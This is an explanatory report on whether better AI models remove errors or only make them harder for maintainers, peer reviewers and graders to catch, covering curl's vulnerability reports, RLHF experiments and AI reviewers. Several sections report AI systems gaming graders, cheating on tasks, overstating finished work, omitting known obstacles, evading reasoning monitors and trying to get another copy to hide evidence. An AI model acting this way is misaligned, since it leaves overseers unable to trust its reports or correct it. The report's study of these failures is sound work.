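Software maintainers can also test AI-written claims. A report of a security flaw can include a *reproducer*, a file or short program meant to trigger the flaw. If the reproducer doesn't trigger it, the maintainers have good reason to doubt the report.

The best public record comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Project leader Daniel Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), include a typical early slop report. It attributed a crash that never happened to a function that didn't exist, and the AI had invented the debugging session offered as evidence.

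Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop, while only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Most reports were neither, though he suspected that AI was behind many of those too. The situation had changed by April 2026, according to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and figures in Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. The table also includes a batch of reports from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans free software for flaws.

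| | Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% | not given |
| April 2026 | about 1 a day | 15–16% | about 30% |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

By October, nearly every report involved AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop had been practically gone since spring. He no longer calls these reports slop because they are typically accurate, though far too long.

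Linux developers describe a similar change. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer, said in March 2026 that the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, most were solid, but many were duplicates from researchers using similar tools. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that AI reports had made the list almost entirely unmanageable.

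Testing a report can still take a lot of work. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) says the initial assessment takes anywhere from hours to several days, usually for several members of a seven-person team. In his 2026 slides, he adds that better reports take longer. He also quotes the company Contrast Security on a scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour. In October 2026, curl began handling all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026) attributes this change entirely to the volume of reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

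### Better models, better tools or less money?

Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026, and Stenberg says the improvement began in March. Removing the reward may have driven away people who were submitting AI output for the money. That would reduce the number of bad reports and raise the share of good ones.

It wouldn't produce more genuine reports, though. In the first half of 2025, curl received two reports a week and 5% were genuine, which came to one genuine vulnerability about every ten weeks. By April 2026, it received one report a day and 15–16% were genuine, or about one a week. Stenberg found the same trend in 27 other projects through a poll he calls unscientific. He said in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that the change was "primarily because the tooling has improved", and that HackerOne, the website that handles curl's reports, had done basically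 nothing new that could explain it.

"Tooling" covers both the models and the software that runs them, and the two are hard to separate in the record because reporters rarely tell curl which model they used. Some evidence suggests that software and human checking matter a lot. The security company AISLE (2026) was already finding real flaws in curl in late 2025, with AI tools and a team of people, while other reporters were still sending slop, so the models available at the time could evidently support good work.

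Authors can also run the tests themselves. A person whose AI suggests 50 flaws can run the reproducers, discard the 45 flaws that fail to reproduce and submit the other five. Maintainers would then see far fewer errors even if the model made as many as before. Better models probably explain part of the improvement at curl, but the figures cover only submitted reports, so they can't show how large that part is.

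### What remains when the test is cheap

Four of OSS-Scanner's 45 reports were wrong despite passing a good test. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five real vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs among the 45. Three of the other four reports weren't bugs. The last had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

Most of the mistakes were therefore about how much a bug mattered. A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but maintainers have to judge whether an attacker could realistically exploit the bug. Stenberg thinks AI is still weak at this, though he says human reporters are too. Curl had also recently become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability, which partly explains why the confirmed share was lower than in April.

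These cases support the optimists on tasks where a reliable test exists and is easy to run. A computer can easily reject invented functions and invalid proof steps, and more capable systems now produce much more work that passes. Pessimists expect this too. Their prediction is about fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a set of experiments implies about a system that doesn't exist yet, which neither Lean nor a reproducer can settle.

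Even in software, some claims can't be checked mechanically. A reproducer can prove that a flaw exists, but no comparable test can prove that a program as large as curl has none. In August 2026, according to AISLE, other AI security systems had reported no additional vulnerabilities in curl. AISLE then submitted 29 findings, 28 of which were valid.

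## Does training remove errors or make them harder to see?

Training can both remove errors and make them harder to see. It removes the errors that reviewers notice, but if reviewers can't tell right answers from wrong ones, it can also make a model better at defending the wrong ones. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally do better on tests of honest reporting, but those tests count only the faults that someone detected.

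### What approval rewards

Developers often train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This makes the model more accurate because correct answers tend to get good ratings, but a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward.

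In an invented example, 40% of a model's answers are correct, 50% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a subtle one. A reviewer approves 90% of the correct answers, 10% of those with obvious errors and 70% of those with subtle errors. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Invented figures | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
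|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 75% | 86% |
| Obvious error | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Subtle error | 10% | 15% | 13% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 55% | 36% |

Obvious errors disappear first because the reviewer rejects nine out of ten of them. Subtle errors become more common at first because the reviewer approves them far more often than obvious ones. They decline later because the reviewer approves correct answers even more often. After two rounds, the error rate has fallen from 60% to 14%, but the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the remaining errors.

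Training works less well on questions that the model can rarely answer. If 1% of its answers are correct at the start, 89% contain obvious errors and 10% contain subtle errors, then after two rounds 12% are correct and 74% contain subtle errors. Correct answers would not outnumber subtle errors until the tenth round, and they never would if the reviewer approved correct answers and subtle errors equally often. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this optimisation pressure, and tests that reward guessing have a similar effect.

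### Many attempts at a hard problem

A model can also get a wrong answer past review without any training, if someone has it try repeatedly and keeps an answer the reviewer accepts. Suppose a model is right on 1% of its attempts at a hard problem, and the reviewer misses 10% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of right ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 990 are wrong and the reviewer accepts 99 of them. Ten are right and the reviewer accepts nine. So 99 of the 108 accepted answers, about 92%, are wrong.

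More attempts don't change that percentage, but they make it more likely that the reviewer accepts something. One attempt has an 11% chance of acceptance. If the reviewer judges each attempt independently, 50 attempts have an over 99% chance of giving the user at least one approved answer, though that answer is probably wrong.

This reviewer is as good as the one in the earlier example, where only 10% of accepted papers were wrong, but the old model in that example was right half the time. If a model were right on 10% of attempts, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall to 50%. To reach 50% with the 1% model, the reviewer would have to miss fewer than one wrong answer in 100. Better models therefore help a lot on any given problem, but people have most reason to use repeated attempts on problems that a model seldom solves.

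A developer who rewarded every accepted answer in this example would be rewarding a wrong one 92% of the time.

### An experiment with hurried reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether RLHF misleads people. The study trained small models on two tasks and asked people to judge their answers from before and after training.

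In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate a person checking in a hurry.

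| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These percentages cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The model's accuracy barely changed, but evaluators approved its answers more often. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

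Training first removed the errors that were easiest to see. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model made fewer of the mistakes that students checked for first, and its code became harder to read. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs from untrained models often failed the evaluator's first test.

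Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often when they were wrong. This suggests the problem came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A partly failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to build on this work and found serious problems with the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut each story so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

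When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They then kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but this time it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also depend on the choice of model.

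The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming result is less affected. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies have to shorten texts during training, and that reviewers with little time can't check long articles either.

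Because reviewers lacked the full text, the reading experiment is a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, where a developer can give them the whole story. It may be a better guide to fuzzy tasks, such as judging what an experiment implies about a future AI system. Reviewers of those tasks have no full text to consult, so they may have to reward mostly how persuasive an argument is.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%. In a marketplace test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements). The study measured how often such language appeared, so it doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed.

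### Overselling in current models

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks something similar is happening in the models people use for work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he writes that AI's ability to make its work look good is improving faster than its ability to do good work, especially where the work is hard to check. He bases this mainly on long, difficult projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in which the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what was missing.

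In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they covered had changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

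Greenblatt mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check work in training. If graders penalise a visible failure more than a missing part, a model can score better by skipping the part it might get wrong. He doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging his projects. He also saw more cheating when he generated several attempts and kept the best, as one would expect if the selection favours work that only looks successful.

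His account has no systematic counts, and he was pushing the models to their limits. He says it is often unclear whether a failure came from bad incentives or lack of ability. In his experience, Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often than Opus 4.5 but cheated more, possibly because he had started giving it harder tasks.

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that these exact problems will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost gone. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. He calls a future in which highly capable AI still behaves this way "Slopolis".

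### When cheating changes the score

Hidden cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR (2026) encountered this problem in its task-length estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted an attempt as cheating if it exploited faults in the test or broke the task's rules.

| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
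| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Even the lowest depends on METR having caught all the cheating, since any cheating it missed would count as a success.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. It would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to Colliander's *Avslöjandet* (2026), in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour during training or evaluation, some involving invented figures or hidden mistakes.

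### Rewarding models for admitting mistakes

Training can also reward a model for revealing its errors. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers as usual, then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores this "confession" only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer, so a model can earn reward for admitting that it cheated without losing any reward for the answer itself.

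Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that cheats on a task might not also cheat in its confession. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. If it then falsely denies cheating in the confession, it might again fool the grader half the time. But if it admits cheating, it can point to exactly where it cheated, which is easy to verify. Honesty earns more reward if the grader accepts such admissions more than half the time.

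OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to label them with the required word counts whether or not the counts were right. The grader's scores rose while true accuracy fell. The same grader also scored the model's confessions about its failures, yet the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all its failures.

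Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the confession rate depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would have confessed to 89% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, but to only 56% if it misbehaved in 10%.

A confession doesn't correct the answer, so the method does more to catch errors than to prevent them. It also works best on faults the model can recognise. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about what it is asked but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

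In research, this would probably help with the selective reporting that Owen and Bye found, because the agents recorded the purpose of their repeated runs in their logs. It would help less with the agent whose faulty check marked 41 of 41 experiments as complete, because that agent had no record of a problem to disclose.

### Honesty scores from one model to the next

Developers' own tests mostly show progress. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 shows markedly less hallucination and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6, and that the company's more capable recent models are better aligned than Sonnet 5. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives results from MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false. Claude Mythos Preview stayed honest in 95.4% of cases, compared with 90.3% for Opus 4.6, though Opus 4.6 had done worse than an earlier model.

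Cheating also fell. *Section 4a*, another summary of the same system card, reports that on coding problems that cannot be solved honestly, Opus 4.6 cheated in 45% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 37.5%. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates were 37.5% and 20%. Greenblatt remains sceptical, partly because developers try to improve the measures they report, and partly because misbehaviour tends to appear on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which a fixed test may no longer include.

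Good honesty results also don't guarantee truthful research papers. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentator's review of that model's system card, describes the model as quite a bit more honest, but the model failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 papers.

Independent tests are consistent with the developers' figures. The start-up Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a test instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the rates across 25 scenarios were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large between recent models suggest that low rates depend heavily on how a developer trains a model.

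However, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to OpenAI's system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. These abilities make a low rate of detected cheating weaker evidence of honesty.

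### How to tell hidden errors from removed ones

One test is to review the same papers twice, first quickly and then with much more time and access to the code and logs. Suppose quick review finds errors in 30 of an old model's 100 papers and 10 of a new model's 100. If thorough review finds errors in 40 and 14, most of the errors are gone, because quick review still catches about seven in ten of the flawed papers. If thorough review finds errors in 40 and 35, the new model has mostly learned to make errors that quick review misses.

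Researchers can also compare errors that the training grader could detect with those it couldn't. If both kinds become rarer, the model has probably improved in general. If only the detectable errors become rarer, training may have taught the model what the grader checks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' results for Opus 5.5 raise this possibility, though nobody outside Anthropic knows what the model's training rewarded.

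A third test compares the faults a model reports unprompted with those it reports when asked. The gap may shrink because the model reports more faults unprompted, in which case its reports have become more honest. But if the gap shrinks because the model reports fewer faults when asked, while independent checks find as many as before, the errors have become harder to see.

If a developer penalises a model every time a monitor flags misconduct, fewer flags could mean less misconduct or better concealment. A monitor that the developer never used in training gives better evidence, which is one reason METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against its models' written reasoning. METR thinks that ruling out the possibility that a model has learned to evade monitors would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't get in an ordinary test before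 release.

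## Can human experts still catch the errors?

Specialists with enough time can still catch subtle errors in AI-written work, but ordinary peer review lets even obvious ones through. There is much less evidence on whether reviewers catch a smaller share of errors with each new generation of models.

### A large test of older models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) was an early large study of the problem. (This team is different from the Zhou and colleagues who tested AI judges.) The study covered 32 language models, from the smallest GPT-3 of 2020 to the GPT-4 of 2023. Ten came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and 12 from BLOOM, an open scientific project.

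The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from people's expectations, then asked it in 15 wordings. They sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and *avoidant*, a category that included refusals, evasions and text that didn't answer the question.

Larger models, and those with extra training on instructions or human feedback, got more questions right. They also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave wrong answers where earlier models had given none. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. Models seldom became much more cautious as questions got harder, so users couldn't count on a model to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly.

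This shift can let more errors through even if people check just as well as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong. A later model gets 55 right, avoids five and gets 40 wrong. If a checker accepts every right answer and catches 70% of the wrong ones, the checker misses six of the early model's errors and 12 of the later model's. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises only from 17% to 18%, although the later model gets nearly twice as many questions right.

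Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge the models' answers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Study* (2024), the participants got it wrong on 10% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. The article seems to mean that they accepted those shares of the wrong answers, which would put the catch rate at no more than 90% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones. (It could be lower, because participants could also answer "unsure".)

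People could reliably check only easy sums and many of the anagrams. Unscrambling "ngiotuq" may take a while, but checking that "quoting" uses the same letters takes seconds. Few research results are so much easier to check than to produce.

In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded that user supervision "is not the solution". The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for research, because most participants were not experts in what they were checking. The published results on human checking also compare easy questions with hard ones, not older models with newer ones. They suggest that people will miss more errors as they give models harder work, but not that a better model's errors are harder to catch on the same question.

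### What has changed since

Some of these findings don't hold for later models. More capable models used to decline fewer questions, but this is no longer always true. Google's Gemini 4 models usually abstain when they don't know a fact, though GPT-5.5 usually guesses.

Zhou and colleagues also found almost no level of difficulty at which a model was reliably right. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". Their study left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, both of which can prevent such mistakes. They later collected examples of similar faults in o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those models are now old too.

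Recent models make few errors on some narrow tests. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports nearly perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, although models from different companies gave the same wrong answers to the hardest ones. A reviewer who took this agreement as confirmation would have accepted those errors.

Other weaknesses have lasted longer. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models on educational assessment and found that most were highly accurate when they finished the task, but several that did very well on one run failed completely on another. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a test of whether models could tell if research supported a given hypothesis. The free ChatGPT-5 mini was about as accurate in 2025 as ChatGPT-3.5 had been in 2024. Neither was a leading model at the time, so the result reflects the models many people use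 more than the best ones available.

These later tests measured the models and didn't repeat the human part of the *Nature* study, so the figures of 10% and 40% may not apply to people checking the output of current models.

### When good writing stops meaning good work

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they use rough signs of quality to decide where to look. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao says bad writing used to be one such sign, because terrible mathematicians were also terrible mathematical writers who would emphasise the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal".

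A sign of quality is useful only if good work shows it more often than bad work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all papers are sound, and that 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the flawed ones are well written. A well-written paper then has an 80% chance of being sound. If authors use AI to polish their writing until 95% of both kinds are well written, that chance drops to 50%, and reviewers can no longer use good writing to judge whether a paper is sound. This can happen even if the flaws are no subtler than before.

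A small study shows that such signs can mislead even academics. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to reward long, formally structured answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant or reliable. One evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer for being too brief.

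Some questions in the last round were about things that didn't exist. One asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the problem, even though they all knew the purpose of the experiment. They belonged to the research team and were judging chatbot answers, so the study is only weak evidence about how specialists review research.

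Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested writing complexity as a sign of quality on a much larger scale, using 2.1 million preprints. They estimated which authors had used AI from patterns in the wording of abstracts, and measured complexity by the length of sentences and words. For preprints from 2023 onwards, their stand-in for quality was whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the work by June 2024.

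More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Expert reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same pattern.

Many reviewers therefore seem to have noticed weak work beneath elaborate prose, which is better news for human review than Tao's remark suggests. However, the study measured quality by the reviewers' own verdicts, so a bad paper that fooled its reviewers counted as a good one. It can't show how many polished but weak papers reviewers accepted.

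The pattern also doesn't prove that AI made the papers worse, since weaker researchers may have been more likely to use it. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), which analysed 69,209 articles in health informatics, concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship. This is another reason to judge papers by their content, although that takes reviewers longer.

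Experts may have less time to catch errors. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors posted 36% to 60% more preprints after they began using AI, depending on the archive. Kusumegi's team warns that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may rely more on the author's reputation or university. This would put unknown researchers at a disadvantage without showing whether anyone's results were right.

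### Obvious errors at a leading conference

In 2025, reviewers at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, missed fabricated citations, which are much easier to catch. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* that the company GPTZero checked 4,841 accepted papers and confirmed 100 such citations. They appeared in 51 or 53 papers (the report gives both numbers), and at least three reviewers had evaluated each paper.

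Many of the citations were crude. One listed its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Several gave a preprint number ending in "XXXX". A single paper contained at least 13 of the 100 citations.

Nobody needs expert knowledge to doubt a reference by "Firstname Lastname", so the reviewers who missed it probably hadn't read the reference list closely. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that NeurIPS had instructed them to flag hallucinations. But they were under growing pressure, since submissions rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025. The episode is good evidence that reviewers overlook errors, but not that errors have become subtler.

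A fake citation is weak evidence that the research was wrong. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for example, have given a model a partial reference to complete and format. Genuine citations also don't show that the experiments were run.

How often reviewers catch fabricated citations is unknown, because GPTZero checked only accepted papers. About 1.1% of those papers had a fabricated citation. If the rate among rejected papers was higher, say 5%, reviewers may have been filtering out many of the affected submissions, whether or not they noticed the citations. If it was also about 1%, review made no difference to this problem.

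GPTZero sells software that detects fabricated citations, so it benefits when such findings attract attention. It had earlier reported 50 fabricated citations in papers under review for ICLR 2026, and ICLR then hired it to check submissions. But the company says a person verified every citation it flagged at NeurIPS, and it published examples that anyone can look up. Its commercial interest is more reason to doubt its broader claims about a crisis in peer review than its finding that these citations are fake.

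### What specialists can catch

Reviewers catch errors much more often when they have more time and know the subject well. All three First Proof referees who read ChatGPT's proof with an invented theorem caught the error. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had only minutes, often approved wrong answers. The two results come from different tasks and models, so they can't show whether catch rates have changed over time.

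Expertise also can't make up for missing evidence. Even a specialist can't tell that a figure in an agent's paper differs from the logs without seeing the logs, and a non-specialist who has them could find the mismatch. A low catch rate may therefore mean that reviewers didn't receive the right files, which a journal could fix more easily than it could find better reviewers.

Neither the *Nature* study nor First Proof reports the share of errors that experts catch in research papers by successive models. Measuring it would take a lot of work, partly because better models make fewer errors. If the catch rate fell from 80% for one model to 60% for the next, researchers would need about 80 flawed papers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standard. GPT-6 Astra failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on four of 15 papers. At that rate, it would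 have to write about 300 papers to produce 80 flawed ones, and someone would need to identify the flawed ones independently.

Testing reviewers with planted errors would save effort, but those errors may not resemble the mistakes a model makes. Researchers could instead measure what share of the errors found in a thorough review are also caught in a quick one. The thorough review would still miss some errors, so this catch rate would probably be too high, but comparing the rates for different models could be informative.

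### Reviewers missed human errors too

Human review was never fully reliable, so people who expect slop to fade can reasonably object that AI research shouldn't be held to a standard that human research doesn't meet. In 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reviewer then found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix. Review caught that error, but the mathematician Andrew Granville told Live Science that some famous papers are wrong because of small problems of language. Kevin Buzzard took up formal proof because he worried that human proofs were incomplete and incorrect.

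A few missed errors in AI papers don't show that review has got worse, as the objection says. If reviewers miss the same share of errors in human and AI papers, replacing human authors with a more accurate model would leave fewer wrong papers in a literature of the same size. A fair comparison would measure the share of errors reviewers miss in both kinds of paper under the same conditions.

But reviewers may miss a larger share of errors in AI papers. Wiles understood his own proof, so he could answer the reviewer's questions and eventually repair it. Buzzard points out that some papers have 20 authors and nobody understands the whole, but in his account each author still understands their own part. A person who submits an agent's paper may understand none of it. Reviewers also used to spot some weak human papers by their bad writing, and AI removes that sign.

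AI will also increase the number of papers, so reviewers will have to read more of them, just as carefully, to catch the same share of errors.

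## Can AI reviewers keep pace with AI authors?

AI reviewers have improved a lot since 2025 and now catch some errors that human authors overlooked for months. It is less clear whether they are keeping pace with AI authors, because researchers have mostly tested them on human mistakes and planted errors. Different models also tend to miss the same errors, so a second AI reviewer often helps less than its own catch rate suggests.

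Progress in AI could help reviewers as much as it helps authors. In the earlier invented example, reviewers accepted six of the new model's ten wrong papers. If newer reviewers had still caught 90% of wrong papers, they would have accepted only one.

### Real errors in published papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test made up of 83 published papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one, so a reader would have had to check about 16 reports to find one known error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 did much worse on proofs but found 44.4% of the duplicated figures.

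A year later, in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google (2026) reported far better results on part of SPOT. Their test used 29 errors in equations and proofs from maths and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single reading, while the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), using the same model, found 89.7%. PAT divides a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones and then combines the reports.

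These figures can't be compared directly with o3's 21.1%, which covers every type of error and comes from a stricter grader. The newer model's training data may also have included some of the retraction notices. Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false alarms PAT raised on these papers. Models have very probably improved at this task, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Errors that people had missed

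PAT has also found errors that nobody knew about. Google offered it to authors before they submitted to the computer science conferences STOC and ICML, and it reviewed over 4,700 submissions. In a survey afterwards, 11.6% of STOC respondents and 35.4% of ICML respondents said it had found significant errors in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months".

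Only 857 authors replied, and those who had good experiences may have been more likely to reply. Many also received false criticism. Just 56% of the STOC group and 65% of the ICML group found the feedback mostly or entirely factual. But an author who knows the paper can usually dismiss false criticism, and finding a fatal error before submission is worth some wasted time.

Human reviewers perform poorly on some of these tasks. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. People and models may also notice different errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of those four, but also found three that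 the evaluator missed.

### What reviewers catch depends on what they are asked

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then tested 12 AI reviewers on them. Their own system, Skepthical, caught 71% of the astrophysics errors and 77% of the machine-learning ones. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61% and 81%. Even when the errors were designed to be subtle, the strongest reviewers caught between 57% and 73% of them.

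Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11% of the machine-learning errors when the prompt only asked for a referee report, and 51% when the prompt explained what to check and how. A low catch rate may therefore mean that nobody asked the model to look for errors, which is easy to fix.

Access to evidence helps only if the reviewer uses it. Claude Code could download the works that the astrophysics papers cited, but it never did. Skepthical, which has to read them by design, caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer caught more than 27%.

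Other reviewers have done much worse. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted reasoning error, and the best system caught only 27% of the errors. That system ran on a small model, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models. The system sometimes recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review.

A high catch rate is also worthless if the reviewer objects to everything. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost every published article it read. Zubeldia and colleagues' stronger reviewers were more discriminating, and for most of them, less than 10% of the criticisms of unaltered papers were clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in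 machine learning.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

The results are worse when an author sets out to fool the reviewer. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, then had three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) review them. At an acceptance threshold set to match the ICLR 2025 conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the papers presented their results. At a more lenient threshold, they accepted up to 82%.

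The AI reviewers sometimes flagged integrity concerns about a paper but still gave it an acceptance-level score. Depending on the type of paper, o3 did this for 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged.

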